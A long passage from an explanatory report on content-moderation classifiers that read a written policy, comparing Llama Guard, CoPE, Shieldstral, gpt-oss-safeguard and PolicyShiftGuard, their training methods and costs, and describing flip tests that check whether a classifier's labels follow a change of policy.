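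Together with the OpenAI test, this suggests that both explanations are partly right. A classifier already does well under a new policy that resembles its old one, which leaves little for the prompt to improve. There is more room for the prompt to help when the policies differ, but that may also be when the classifier is least able to use it.

### Why category scores fall further

An adopter may need to know which rule a message breaks. The children's game, for example, escalates questions about drugs to a human but might just block an insult. Llama Guard's scores for OpenAI's separate categories were lower than its overall score, largely because of how the team calculated them. The team ran the test once per category, with only that category in the prompt, and counted every message outside the category as a negative, even if it broke a different rule. If Llama Guard flagged a violent message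 when the prompt contained only the hate category, the team counted this as a mistake, although the message was unsafe.

Mistakes like this are common when taxonomies divide harm differently. Meta put violence and hate in one category, while OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. A threat against an ethnic group is unsafe under both policies, but Meta did not train Llama Guard to distinguish the three OpenAI categories that might apply. Meta's rules also had no specific guidance for harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the performance gap but did not eliminate it.

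Newer classifiers have the same difficulty. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine existing safety datasets into a set of 32,460 samples and relabeled them under a shared taxonomy of 15 unsafe categories. They accepted a label if three commercial language models agreed on it, and sent the remaining 12,327 samples to human annotators. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 separated safe from unsafe samples with 70% accuracy, but its average F1 across the categories was under 4%. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was less accurate at separating safe from unsafe samples, at 64%, but better at identifying the category, with an average F1 of 41%.

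Retraining helped far more than any prompt in these studies. After training on part of the new dataset, Llama Guard 3 reached 88% accuracy and an average category F1 of 69%. The other retrained guard models scored within a few points of it, however badly they had done before. When Mo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on two source datasets kept out of training, its category F1 fell to 29%. The taxonomy was the same, so the drop came from the change in content. Rare categories may exaggerate the drop, because the average weights all categories equally. But a company that retrains a classifier on public data labeled under its own rules should still expect worse performance when it uses the classifier on its own users' messages.

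Earlier training under a different policy can reduce the amount of data needed for retraining. When Inan and colleagues retrained the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat, it needed only a fifth of the training data, at most about 2,000 messages, to perform as well as Llama 2, the general model it was built on, did after retraining on the full set. A small company could plausibly label that many messages.

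Part of this head start may have little to do with safety. Before any retraining, Llama 2 couldn't produce answers in the required format, so the team scored it as zero, while Llama Guard scored 0.626. Llama 2 may have needed some of ToxicChat's examples just to learn to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The comparison supports starting from a guard model instead of a raw language model, but it doesn't show which company's guard model to start from.

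### Tests built from other companies' policies

The transfer results for the first Llama Guard come from testing a 2023 classifier mainly against one other company's taxonomy. Roblox has since made a similar comparison, but it used F1 scores and tested its own guard model. Nandwana and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4% on OpenAI's test set and 3.5% on Roblox's. Roblox's model scored 70.3% on OpenAI's test set and 79.6% on Roblox's.

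Llama Guard 3's score of 3.5% is surprisingly low. Unless nearly all its flags were wrong, it caught only about 2% of Roblox's violations. Rules unique to Roblox can't fully explain this, because hate speech and terrorism alone account for around a fifth of the violating examples, and Meta has rules on both. Roblox may prohibit much milder content than Meta does, which would make sense for a platform with many children. The team's prompting may also have put Llama Guard at a disadvantage, and the paper doesn't specify what policy text each rival received.

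A comparison between two versions of Roblox's own model is easier to interpret, because both used the same base model and training method. Most of the full version's training data came from public safety datasets, and language models wrote the rest, starting from Roblox's policy. Without the examples written by language models, the score on Roblox's test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, so most of the model's advantage on that test came from examples made for Roblox's rules.

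*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models against many organizations' policies. The policies came from more than 150 real documents in eight domains. The social media documents included the rules of platforms such as Instagram, Reddit and YouTube, and the human resources documents included the conduct rules of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Other domains used documents from regulators and professional bodies, and laws such as the EU AI Act.

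The team used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote pairs of examples on the same topic, one that broke a given rule and one that was safe. These pairs make the test harder, because a classifier that reacts only to the topic will get one of the two wrong. The dataset has over 100,000 examples. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for five of the 19 guard models in some of the domains.

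| Guard model | Online communities | EU AI Act | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 70.5 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 36.2 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 51.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 16.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Safe and unsafe examples are about equally common in this dataset, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of around 67%. Llama Guard 4 beats that in only one of these domains. Microsoft's Azure service scores zero in finance because its categories, which Inan and colleagues list as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, don't cover insider trading. Granite Guardian's broad coverage may be partly due to IBM's catch-all criterion for harmful content.

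A newer version isn't always more portable either. Llama Guard 4 did slightly better than Llama Guard 2 on online communities, but it scored only 5.3% on the EU AI Act, compared with 47.8% for Llama Guard 2. A company that tested the older model against its own rules would have to repeat the test before upgrading.

The scores vary almost as much within a single policy. On Instagram's rules, the guard models had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which includes impersonation. Even Meta's classifiers made many errors on Instagram's rules, although Meta owns the platform. The first Llama Guard averaged 0.294 across 23 Instagram categories, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.605. Much of the improvement came in subjects that were poorly covered in the first Llama Guard's taxonomy, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech,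 Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor.

Most errors were misses. Across the social media policies, the models' average precision was 70% and their average recall 48%.

Poly-Guard takes its rules from real policies, but a language model wrote its messages, each to break or respect a particular rule. Real users seldom break rules so neatly. Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, so the dataset can't show how a guard model would perform under, say, Indonesian rules. Some of the team also work at Virtue AI, an AI security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing guard models fall short. For these reasons, the exact scores are less trustworthy than the overall pattern, in which most of the models did well on some policies and badly on others.

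### Disagreement without a change of policy

Two classifiers can disagree for reasons other than their policies. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 40 versions of a small language model to detect toxic text. They used the same data and labels each time and changed only the random seed, which set some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose error rates were close to or better than a published reference model's.

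At least one of the 35 versions disagreed with another on 34.2% of the test items. That share rises with the number of versions trained, since each one adds chances for disagreement. The average disagreement between any two versions was 8.3%, which is closer to an adopter's situation. For a second model, with 16 versions kept, the two figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. The versions disagreed more often on text that divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some text the annotators had labeled unanimously.

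This limits what an adopter can conclude from a comparison. Suppose a company trains its own classifier, and it disagrees with a borrowed one on 10% of messages. If two training runs on the company's own labels would have disagreed on 8%, the difference in policy may account for very little of the 10%. Training the in-house classifier several times would show how much disagreement to expect from chance. The company could also take a majority vote across the versions, which should make the labels more stable, though Gomez and colleagues warn that the minority on a contested item is often sizeable, averaging about 14% of versions.

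The 8.3% may be too high for current guard models, because it comes from older, smaller classifiers and difficult datasets. The reference model was right on 83% of items in one dataset and on only 58% to 68% in the other three. More accurate classifiers can't disagree as often. For example, two models that are each wrong on 5% of items can differ on at most 10% of them. No one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with current guard models.

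The nearest later study, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), compares different companies' systems. Seven systems scored over 1.3 million sentences, which combined the names of 125 groups of people with standard hateful, neutral and positive phrases. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. The systems differ in design and training, and nobody matched them for accuracy, so this isn't a strict replication. The scores also don't share a scale, so Perspective's 0.514 and Mistral's 0.943 could lead to the same label if each customer set its threshold accordingly.

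Some of the differences would remain at any threshold. The Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the research gives the example of a sentence that calls a group "great people" but uses a slur to name it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. A company could reasonably want either rule. If its users include people who have reclaimed a slur, for instance, it might prefer to go by sentiment. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so each model had to use the rule it had learned in training.

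## How to build a classifier that reads the policy it is given

Llama Guard 2 had a rule about JP Morgan's competitors in its prompt and still labeled a question about Goldman Sachs as safe. The usual way of training a classifier makes failures like this likely. If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text gives no information about the label, so training doesn't reward the model for using it. The model can label every example correctly by learning what violations usually look like.

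A policy-conditioned classifier should be steerable, meaning that its labels change correctly when the policy text changes. To build one, a developer has to create training data that a model can't label correctly if it ignores the policy, or start from a model that already follows written instructions well. The methods differ mainly in how closely the model has to read the policy to get the right answer.

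### Removing a category from the prompt

When training the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from a prompt and changed the label to "safe". They also deleted random categories that the message didn't violate and kept the label the same, because otherwise the model could have learned that a short list of categories means "safe". They shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't learn to associate a number with a particular kind of harm.

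Suppose a training message asks where to buy a recreational drug. The correct label is unsafe if controlled substances are on the list and safe if they aren't. The model has to check the list, but not much else, because a category's definition never changed in a way that affected the label. The model could rely on the category's name and whatever it had learned to associate with that name.

This is enough for a company that wants to switch off a whole category, but not for the harm-reduction service, which wants to change only part of the drug rule. The method also doesn't train the model on subjects outside Meta's taxonomy. That would explain the Goldman Sachs result, if Meta trained Llama Guard 2 in a similar way.

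### The same message under contradictory policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier whose training also varies the definitions. Zentropi, a content moderation company, built the classifier, called CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), with researchers at Stanford on a 9-billion-parameter Google model. The training data covers seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity.

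The method is called contradictory example training. Each example consists of a policy, a message and the correct label for that message under that policy. For each subject, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict, and labeled the same content under all five. The permissive variants have fewer prohibitions or more exceptions, while the strict ones have more prohibitions or fewer exceptions. Each variant is also phrased differently.

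With five policies per subject, the model could still judge from a policy's general tone how strict it is, and flag more or fewer messages accordingly. For some subjects, however, the team made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting a subcategory or definition, such as one protected group, and leaving the other wording unchanged. These subjects have roughly 15 to 25 policies each. Two of those policies can be nearly identical but require opposite labels for the same message, so the model has to find the clause that determines the label.

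The table shows how this would work for the drug question and its follow-up. CoPE's own drug policies covered sales, so the policies and labels in the table are invented. A 1 means the message breaks the policy.

| Policy | "Is this drug dangerous with my antidepressant?" | "How much of it could I take?" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bans offers to buy or sell recreational drugs | 0 | 0 |
| Bans all discussion of taking recreational drugs, except questions about dangerous combinations or doses | 0 | 0 |
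| Bans all discussion of taking recreational drugs, except questions about dangerous combinations | 0 | 1 |
| Bans all discussion of taking recreational drugs | 1 | 1 |

Each label forms a triplet with its policy and its message, so the table contains eight training examples. A classifier that ignored the policy would give a question the same label under every policy, so it could get at most five of the eight right. A classifier that learned only that the last three policies are generally against talking about drug use would also make mistakes.

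The policies have to be clear, even if they aren't sensible. If a policy banned "inappropriate" talk about drugs, its labels would depend on the labeler's intuition, and the model would learn to rely on intuition again. The team therefore used only policies that people applied consistently, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between labelers. It also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intended. Many companies have such rules. For example, Anthropic bans deceptive campaigning, and Alibaba bans deliberate political falsehoods. CoPE's training included nothing like these rules.

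Most of the labels came from a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4. People mainly checked messages that the tool labeled differently under two wordings of the same policy. If GPT-4 misread both wordings in the same way, CoPE probably learned the misreading.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on both extremes can follow any policy in between. They held back some policies and messages for testing, and CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on them. But most of the held-back policies were variants on the same seven subjects, so the result is better evidence that CoPE can follow a new hate speech policy than that it can follow OpenAI's rule on mass campaign messages. All the training and test data were in English.

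Mistral's classifier has much broader training, but the contrasts in it differ in kind. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) turned every moderation task into a yes/no question about a piece of content. This let them combine public datasets with different taxonomies, because a label from any of them can become the answer to a question. The public text data came to 45.2 million examples.

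They added 4.4 million examples written by a language model. The language model rewrote a harmless text to violate one category but not a closely related one, then wrote a question about each. In one example, the rewritten message cheers on a plan to burn a place down while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is yes to the question about physical violence and no to the question about the related category. A model that only detects harm in general would answer yes to both. The added data raised F1 from 61% to 84% on a taxonomy designed to differ from the training one, although precision fell.

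Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that a model trained on a fixed set of policy labels learns only those policies. Shieldstral's training covers 73 narrow categories, compared with CoPE's seven subjects, so Shieldstral should handle unusual topics better. However, this training mostly teaches the model to identify a message's subject. The drug question would be labelled yes for "Does this message discuss taking drugs?" and no for "Does it offer drugs for sale?" The harm-reduction service needs finer distinctions among messages about taking drugs.

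Shieldstral's prompt also has a field for instructions, which can call for strict or lenient judgment. Each training dataset had its own level of strictness. For example, jailbreak data came with strict instructions and data on answer quality with lenient ones. The model may therefore have learned to recognize the type of data instead of following the instruction, and an operator who asks for lenient judgment might see less change than expected.

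### Reasoning about the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and gives a conclusion. The content can be a user's message, a system's answer or a whole conversation. Because each step of the reasoning becomes part of the text the model works from, the model can apply a complicated policy one clause at a time. For the harm-reduction service, it might establish that the message mentions a controlled substance, find the exception for safety questions, and then check whether anything in the message falls outside that exception.

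OpenAI based the model on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by giving a model policies and content to label, and rewarding the model when its labels matched those of human experts. Because the reward depended on the labels, the model had to learn on its own how to reason from the policy to the label. OpenAI reports that this approach lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new product with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

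Developers can use the model's reasoning to improve the policy. If the model blocks the drug question because it takes "facilitating drug use" to include safety information, the reasoning will probably show that, and the developer can add an exception. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer, so the developer should run the revised policy on the same messages to see whether the labels change. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to ordinary users.

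The main drawback is the amount of computation it takes. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and it fits on a single high-end data center GPU. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. Each token takes little computation, but the model may write hundreds of them before it reaches a conclusion. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

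Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested general-purpose models on images under changing policies. One small model from Alibaba took 0.09 seconds per decision without reasoning and about 20 seconds with it, which is far too long to hold back a chatbot's answer. Its labels followed policy changes more often when it reasoned, though still not very often. Other models and settings may be much faster, so an operator would have to measure the delay on its own system.

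Even OpenAI limits how much content it checks this way. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In other cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user sees the answer, and OpenAI can intervene afterward.

A small company could copy this arrangement, but the fast classifier uses its own taxonomy, and content it doesn't flag never reaches the model that reads the policy. The arrangement would suit the harm-reduction service, because a standard classifier would flag many drug questions and the reasoning model would then let the acceptable ones through. It would suit the children's game less well, because the game bans ordinary swearing and other things a standard classifier may not flag.

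Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write rationales for training examples, using each dataset's own taxonomy and definitions. They kept the datasets' original categories instead of merging them, so the classifier was trained on several taxonomies. More detailed category descriptions led to better rationales and a better classifier, which is a reason for makers to publish full definitions instead of just category names.

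They also varied the order of the rationale, the label and the category, a technique they call input inversion. When the rationale comes first, the label can build on it. Otherwise, the rationale can only justify a label the model has already produced. Training on both orders keeps the model from depending on one output format. In principle, it also lets an operator save computation by asking for the label alone.

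A rationale connects the label to a definition, but this training doesn't require the model to give the same message different labels under different policies. Each dataset has its own messages and taxonomy, so the model could use the style of a message to predict which rules apply, without relying on the policy text. The model also did far worse on Roblox's test when it was trained only on the public datasets. Training on other taxonomies was therefore a poor substitute for training on Roblox's own, which gives some reason to doubt that the model can apply whatever policy it is given.

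### Two policies for one image

Researchers who work on images have gone further in making a model compare policies. Piao and colleagues, who measured how badly an image classifier can transfer between policies, also trained one designed to adapt. They first taught a general model to describe harmful images without judging them. General models tend to describe these images vaguely, so a more permissive model added the missing details to the captions. The general model learned what was in about 100,000 images before it learned any rules about them.

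The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model received an image and a policy and wrote several answers. The correct label under that policy determined the reward, and training made answers with higher rewards more likely. The model didn't have to imitate an answer written in advance. Piao and colleagues consider such imitation a major reason ordinary training ties a model to one policy.

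Training rewarded the model separately for each combination of image and policy. If most images have the same label under most of the policies, a model can collect most of the reward without reading the policy. Song and colleagues tested a version trained with only the reinforcement learning stage, and it scored 4 out of 100 on a measure of how well models handle the same image when the policy changes.

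Song and colleagues trained their classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of policies that give opposite results for the same image. To create the pairs, they separated what an image shows from what a policy allows. Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a real weapon, cannabis or a medical setting, and the team used the majority answer. Each policy is a small program that takes these facts and returns "block" or "pass". A medical policy might allow nudity only in a medical or educational setting, while a family policy blocks it everywhere.

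Under this system, a new policy needs no new labeling, because a computer can apply it to the recorded facts. The reason for every change of label is known too. The same approach could work for text. Someone could record that a message mentions a recreational drug, asks about danger and doesn't ask for a dose, and then work out the label under any number of drug policies. But a wrong fact would cause errors under every policy that used it. The three models agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 facts, but they may share some mistakes.

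Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the classifier should block an image if any of them does. In the first stage of training, the team shuffled the order of the policies and changed their identifiers, so the model couldn't rely on where a rule usually appears. In the second stage, it used pairs of prompts with the same image. One prompt contained a policy that blocks the image, and the other contained a policy that permits it. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, has four parts:

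loss = L_answer + a × L_label + b × L_pair + c × L_category

L_answer penalizes any departure from the correct output text, L_label a wrong choice between blocking and permitting, and L_category a wrong category for a blocked image. The numbers a, b and c set how much weight the last three parts get. The pair loss is:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s_block − s_permit])

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" given the policy that blocks the image, s_permit is its score given the policy that permits the image, and m is the margin by which s_block should exceed s_permit.

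Suppose m is 1. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies, so its pair loss is 1, no matter how well it recognizes nudity or weapons. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. The pair loss alone can't guarantee correct labels. Scores of 5 and 3 make it zero, but the model might still block the image under both policies. L_label is included to prevent that.

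The formula does not require the content to be an image. For the drug question, one prompt could contain the children's game's policy and the other could contain the harm-reduction service's policy. The model would have to score the question clearly higher under the game's policy.

The 7-billion-parameter version of PolicyShiftGuard takes about 0.16 seconds per decision because it doesn't reason before answering. According to its download page, *PolicyShiftGuard 7B*, it gives the verdict and then a short explanation, so the explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. The page describes the model as a research checkpoint and recommends testing it with explicit policies instead of treating it as a universal safety classifier.

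### Decision models

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a language model that returns numbers instead of text. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that users send it a document and a list of questions. They can ask whether a statement is true, which of several options fits, or where something falls on a scale. Willison prefers the name "decision models" for systems that return scores for preset answers in a single pass. Cloudflare and OpenAI soon had similar products.

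Two decision models for safety work, Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B and Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1, followed in October 2026. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) points out that live chat has long depended on fixed classifiers because models that write out an answer take seconds per check. A decision model can read a company's own policy and runs at about the speed of a fixed classifier.

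#### How a score comes out without any text

An ordinary language model gives a score to every token that could come next. A chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often hundreds of times. A classifier can stop after the first run and look only at the scores for the answers it needs. Shieldstral does this with "yes" and "no":

safety score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the score for "yes" is 2 and the score for "no" is 0, the formula gives about 0.88. If the two scores are equal, it gives 0.5. The formula ignores every other token, so the operator's software can always read the model's answer.

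PolicyLM can score many categories in one pass. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes how an earlier, smaller version does this. The prompt lists the categories, each with a special marker in front of it, and then gives the message. The model reads the whole prompt and calculates a score at each marker, so ten categories produce ten scores. PolicyLM-1.7B also scores several categories in one pass, presumably in much the same way.

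A model can accept a policy in this format without reading it closely. Baseten warns that PolicyLM-1B bases its verdict mostly on the content, and that changing a single rule won't reliably change the verdict. The last three drug policies in the table differ by only a few words, so PolicyLM-1B might well treat them alike. The 1.7B version may be better. The single pass isn't necessarily the cause, because the first CoPE also answered with a single token, and its training was designed to make small differences in wording matter.

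#### Why questions affect each other

The makers of the children's game may want to check each message against separate rules on drugs, self-harm and medical advice. They could call the classifier once for each rule, but ten rules would cost about ten times as much as one. Putting all the questions into one prompt costs less, but Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that the verdict on one rule can then influence the verdict on another.

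This can happen because most language models process each token using everything that came before it. When the model reaches the question about self-harm, it has already processed the question about drugs and any sign that the answer is yes. The message could then get a higher score for self-harm than it would if self-harm were the only question. Messages that break one rule often break another, so the model may also have learned in training that one violation makes a second more likely.

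Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to answer each question independently of the others. But it still recommends asking a question again on its own if the answer had low confidence and the operator is about to take a sensitive action, which suggests that the answers still affect each other to some extent. An operator can check for this by reordering the questions, or asking them one at a time, and seeing whether the labels change.

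#### Processing a long policy once

Most decision models are built for a long document and short questions. In safety work the lengths are often reversed, and a policy of several pages may be applied to a one-line message. The policy also stays the same for millions of messages, so reprocessing it for each one wastes a lot of computing power.

If the prompt puts the policy before the message, the server can process the policy once, store the results and reuse them for every message. This works because the model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its internal results for the policy don't depend on the message. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for an earlier CoPE model, shows a prompt with the policy first, and CoPE-B-S1 has special software for reusing the policy.

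Suppose a policy has 5,000 tokens and a million messages have 50 tokens each. Processing the policy again with every message means processing 5.05 billion tokens, compared with about 50 million if the server processes the policy once and stores the results. At Jev's launch price of 4.2 cents per million tokens, the 5.05 billion would cost around $212. A small company could afford that, but a platform with a billion messages would pay around $212,000. The real savings are somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because using the stored results still takes some computation for each message.

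PolicyLM-1B probably can't reuse a policy in this way. It calculates its scores at markers placed before the message, so the results there must depend on the message that follows. Instead, it keeps running costs low by being small. The policy and message together are limited to 2,048 tokens. That may be enough for a company with short live-chat rules, but a detailed policy with definitions and borderline cases could take up most of that space.

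A company that applies different rules to adults and minors can store the results of processing each policy and choose between them for each user. When the company edits a policy, the server has to process the new version once. Long policies therefore take fairly little compute to run, so companies have one less reason to cut exceptions and examples from them.

#### Scores without reasons

Rao (2026) raises the main objection to these models in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*. If CoPE-B-S1 blocks the drug question, the harm-reduction service sees a score but not which policy clause led to it. Splitting the policy into several questions would help, because the separate scores would at least show which rule the model applied. The service could also give the message to gpt-oss-safeguard and read its reasoning. But that reasoning comes from a different model, so it might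 reveal an ambiguity in the policy without explaining CoPE-B-S1's decision.

### Turning the rules into training data

A company can also leave the policy out of the prompt and use it to produce training data. It writes down its rules, has language models generate examples of what the rules allow and forbid, and trains a classifier on those examples. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which are named after the constitution, the written list of rules used to generate the data.

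To create its data, Roblox's team gave a language model a policy document with all its safety categories and definitions and had it write messages that tried to get around the rules, because prompts from existing datasets weren't varied enough for a policy with so many platform-specific rules. Three other models answered the messages, and two more judged whether each exchange broke the policy. The team compared the judges with GPT-4o, which had caught 90% of the violations that human experts found but had also wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable exchanges. A classifier trained on labels of that quality will also learn some of their mistakes.

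With this method, the model learns one policy from thousands of worked examples, including many borderline cases that the written rules don't mention. It needs no policy when it runs, so it can be small and fast, and a badly worded prompt can't cause errors. OpenAI's finding that a well-trained dedicated classifier can beat gpt-oss-safeguard also supports this method, if the generated examples are good enough.

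Changing the rules is harder with a dedicated classifier. With CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, the harm-reduction service can add an exception for advice on doses in a few minutes and test it the same day. With a dedicated classifier, it would have to generate new examples for that rule, remove or relabel the old ones that conflict with it, and train the model again. An unclear rule is also harder to notice, because the language model that writes the examples will use one interpretation in thousands of them, and the finished classifier contains no policy text for anyone to correct.

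The finished classifier is also no more portable than Llama Guard, because it contains one company's rules. Another company would do better to borrow the software that generates the data and run it with its own policy. A new company whose rules still change every week should probably start with a policy-conditioned classifier and have people correct its labels. Once the rules settle, the company can use the corrected labels to train a smaller classifier.

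## Testing whether a classifier follows your policy or its own

A classifier can take a written policy as input and still label messages by the rules it learned in training. Its operator may not notice, because companies' policies agree about most content, so most labels are correct either way. The mistakes appear where a company's rules are unusual, and those rules are usually why it wanted a classifier that could follow a written policy.

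### Why one correct label per message isn't enough

Most test sets give each message a single correct label. A model that has already learned the policy behind those labels can get a perfect score without reading any policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that when testing classifiers like CoPE, the tester must give the model both a message and a policy, and the correct label must depend on the two together.

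Existing data seldom makes this possible. Most public test sets don't include the instructions that their labelers followed, and some instructions are as vague as "label hate speech". Chakrabarti and colleagues found outside datasets with published guidelines for only two of CoPE's seven subjects. For the other five, they had to use their own policies and labels.

Adding a second policy to a test helps only if that policy changes enough of the correct labels. A flip test therefore focuses on content that the two policies label differently. It gives the classifier the same content under each policy and checks whether its label changes to match.

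### A flip test with six messages

A company can run a flip test on its own rules with little more than a spreadsheet:

1. Pick a clause that matters and write two versions of the policy that differ only in that clause.
2. Collect messages whose correct label depends on the clause, plus some controls whose correct label doesn't.
3. Have people label every message under both versions. If they disagree, fix the wording or drop the message.
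4. Run the classifier on every combination of message and policy, in separate calls and at the same threshold.
5. For each message that depends on the clause, count a success only if both labels are correct.

In the invented example below, the strict policy bans all discussion of taking recreational drugs. The relaxed policy is identical except that it allows questions about dangerous combinations. A 1 means the message breaks the policy. "This drug" always refers to a recreational drug.

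| Message | Correct: strict | Correct: relaxed | Classifier: strict | Classifier: relaxed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Is this drug dangerous with my antidepressant?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Is it risky to drink on this drug?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "My friend mixed this drug with heart pills. Is that bad?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Does this drug clash with cold medicine?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How much of this drug could I take?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
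| "Is ibuprofen safe with my antidepressant?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier gets 10 of the 12 labels right, or 83%. But the correct label depends on the exception only for the first four messages. The classifier gets both labels right for two of those four, so its flip score is 50%. A classifier that flagged all talk of recreational drugs under either policy would have a flip score of zero and still get 8 of the 12 labels right.

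A tester should count these two kinds of failure separately because they have different causes. The classifier flagged the antidepressant question under both policies, so it ignored the exception and would block the harm-reduction service's most important question. It allowed the cold medicine question under both, which is an ordinary miss under the strict policy and may have nothing to do with how the classifier handles exceptions.

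The last two messages are controls. A classifier that became more lenient whenever a policy contained the word "except" might pass the first four, but would probably also allow the question about how much to take. Another useful control is to reword the policy or reorder its rules without changing its meaning, which should leave the labels the same.

If the classifier returns scores, the tester should record those too. When Meta rewrote a rule for Llama Guard 2 to cover Goldman Sachs, the score rose sevenfold but stayed under the usual threshold. A tester who saw only the label would conclude that the new rule had no effect. Changing the threshold may help a company when the score moves too little, but not when it doesn't move at all.

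Six messages are enough to explain the method but not to judge a classifier. Even with 100 messages that depend on the clause, a flip score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The test should also include both new bans and new exceptions, because a model that has learned to treat drug talk as harmful will probably follow a ban more readily than an exception.

### Deleting only the rule that a conversation breaks

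Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a one-directional version of this test. They took conversations that broke at least one rule in a list and deleted only the broken rules, which changed the correct label from unsafe to safe. They tested Alibaba's small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, with and without reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that other researchers had trained to apply rules supplied by the user.

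They also put the rules in a different order, which shouldn't affect the labels. The table shows both results, in percent.

| Model | Label changed correctly after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three models with the rules in their original order, so a company that chose by accuracy would have chosen the model that was worst at adjusting to a deleted rule. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell the most when the rules were reordered.

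Deleting the whole list would not have revealed the problem on its own. When Li and colleagues did this, all three models labeled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard therefore responded to whether the prompt contained a policy, but often not to which rules the policy contained.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is possible, but they compared DynaGuard with a smaller model rather than the model it was trained from, so some of the difference could have another cause. They were also introducing their own guard model, which gave them a reason to look for tests that rivals fail.

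The test also favors lenient models, because removing a rule only changes the correct label to safe. With the full list of rules, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9%, which suggests that it missed many violations. A conversation it had labeled safe all along could look like a success once the rule was gone. This bias matters less when comparing DynaGuard with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, since their F1 scores with the full list were almost equal, at 56.6% and 55.1%. The reasoning model still changed its label correctly more than twice as often as DynaGuard.

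### One image under several policies

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues built alongside their image classifier, has 2,000 cases that pair 265 images with 28 policies. 262 of the images are acceptable under some policies and unacceptable under others, so changing the policy can change the correct label in either direction. The policies combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as mainstream social media, medical education, journalism and gaming.

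The main measure is the Policy Shift Score, which gives a model credit only if it correctly handles a change of policy for the same image. The table compares it with F1, both out of 100.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.1 | 18.6 |
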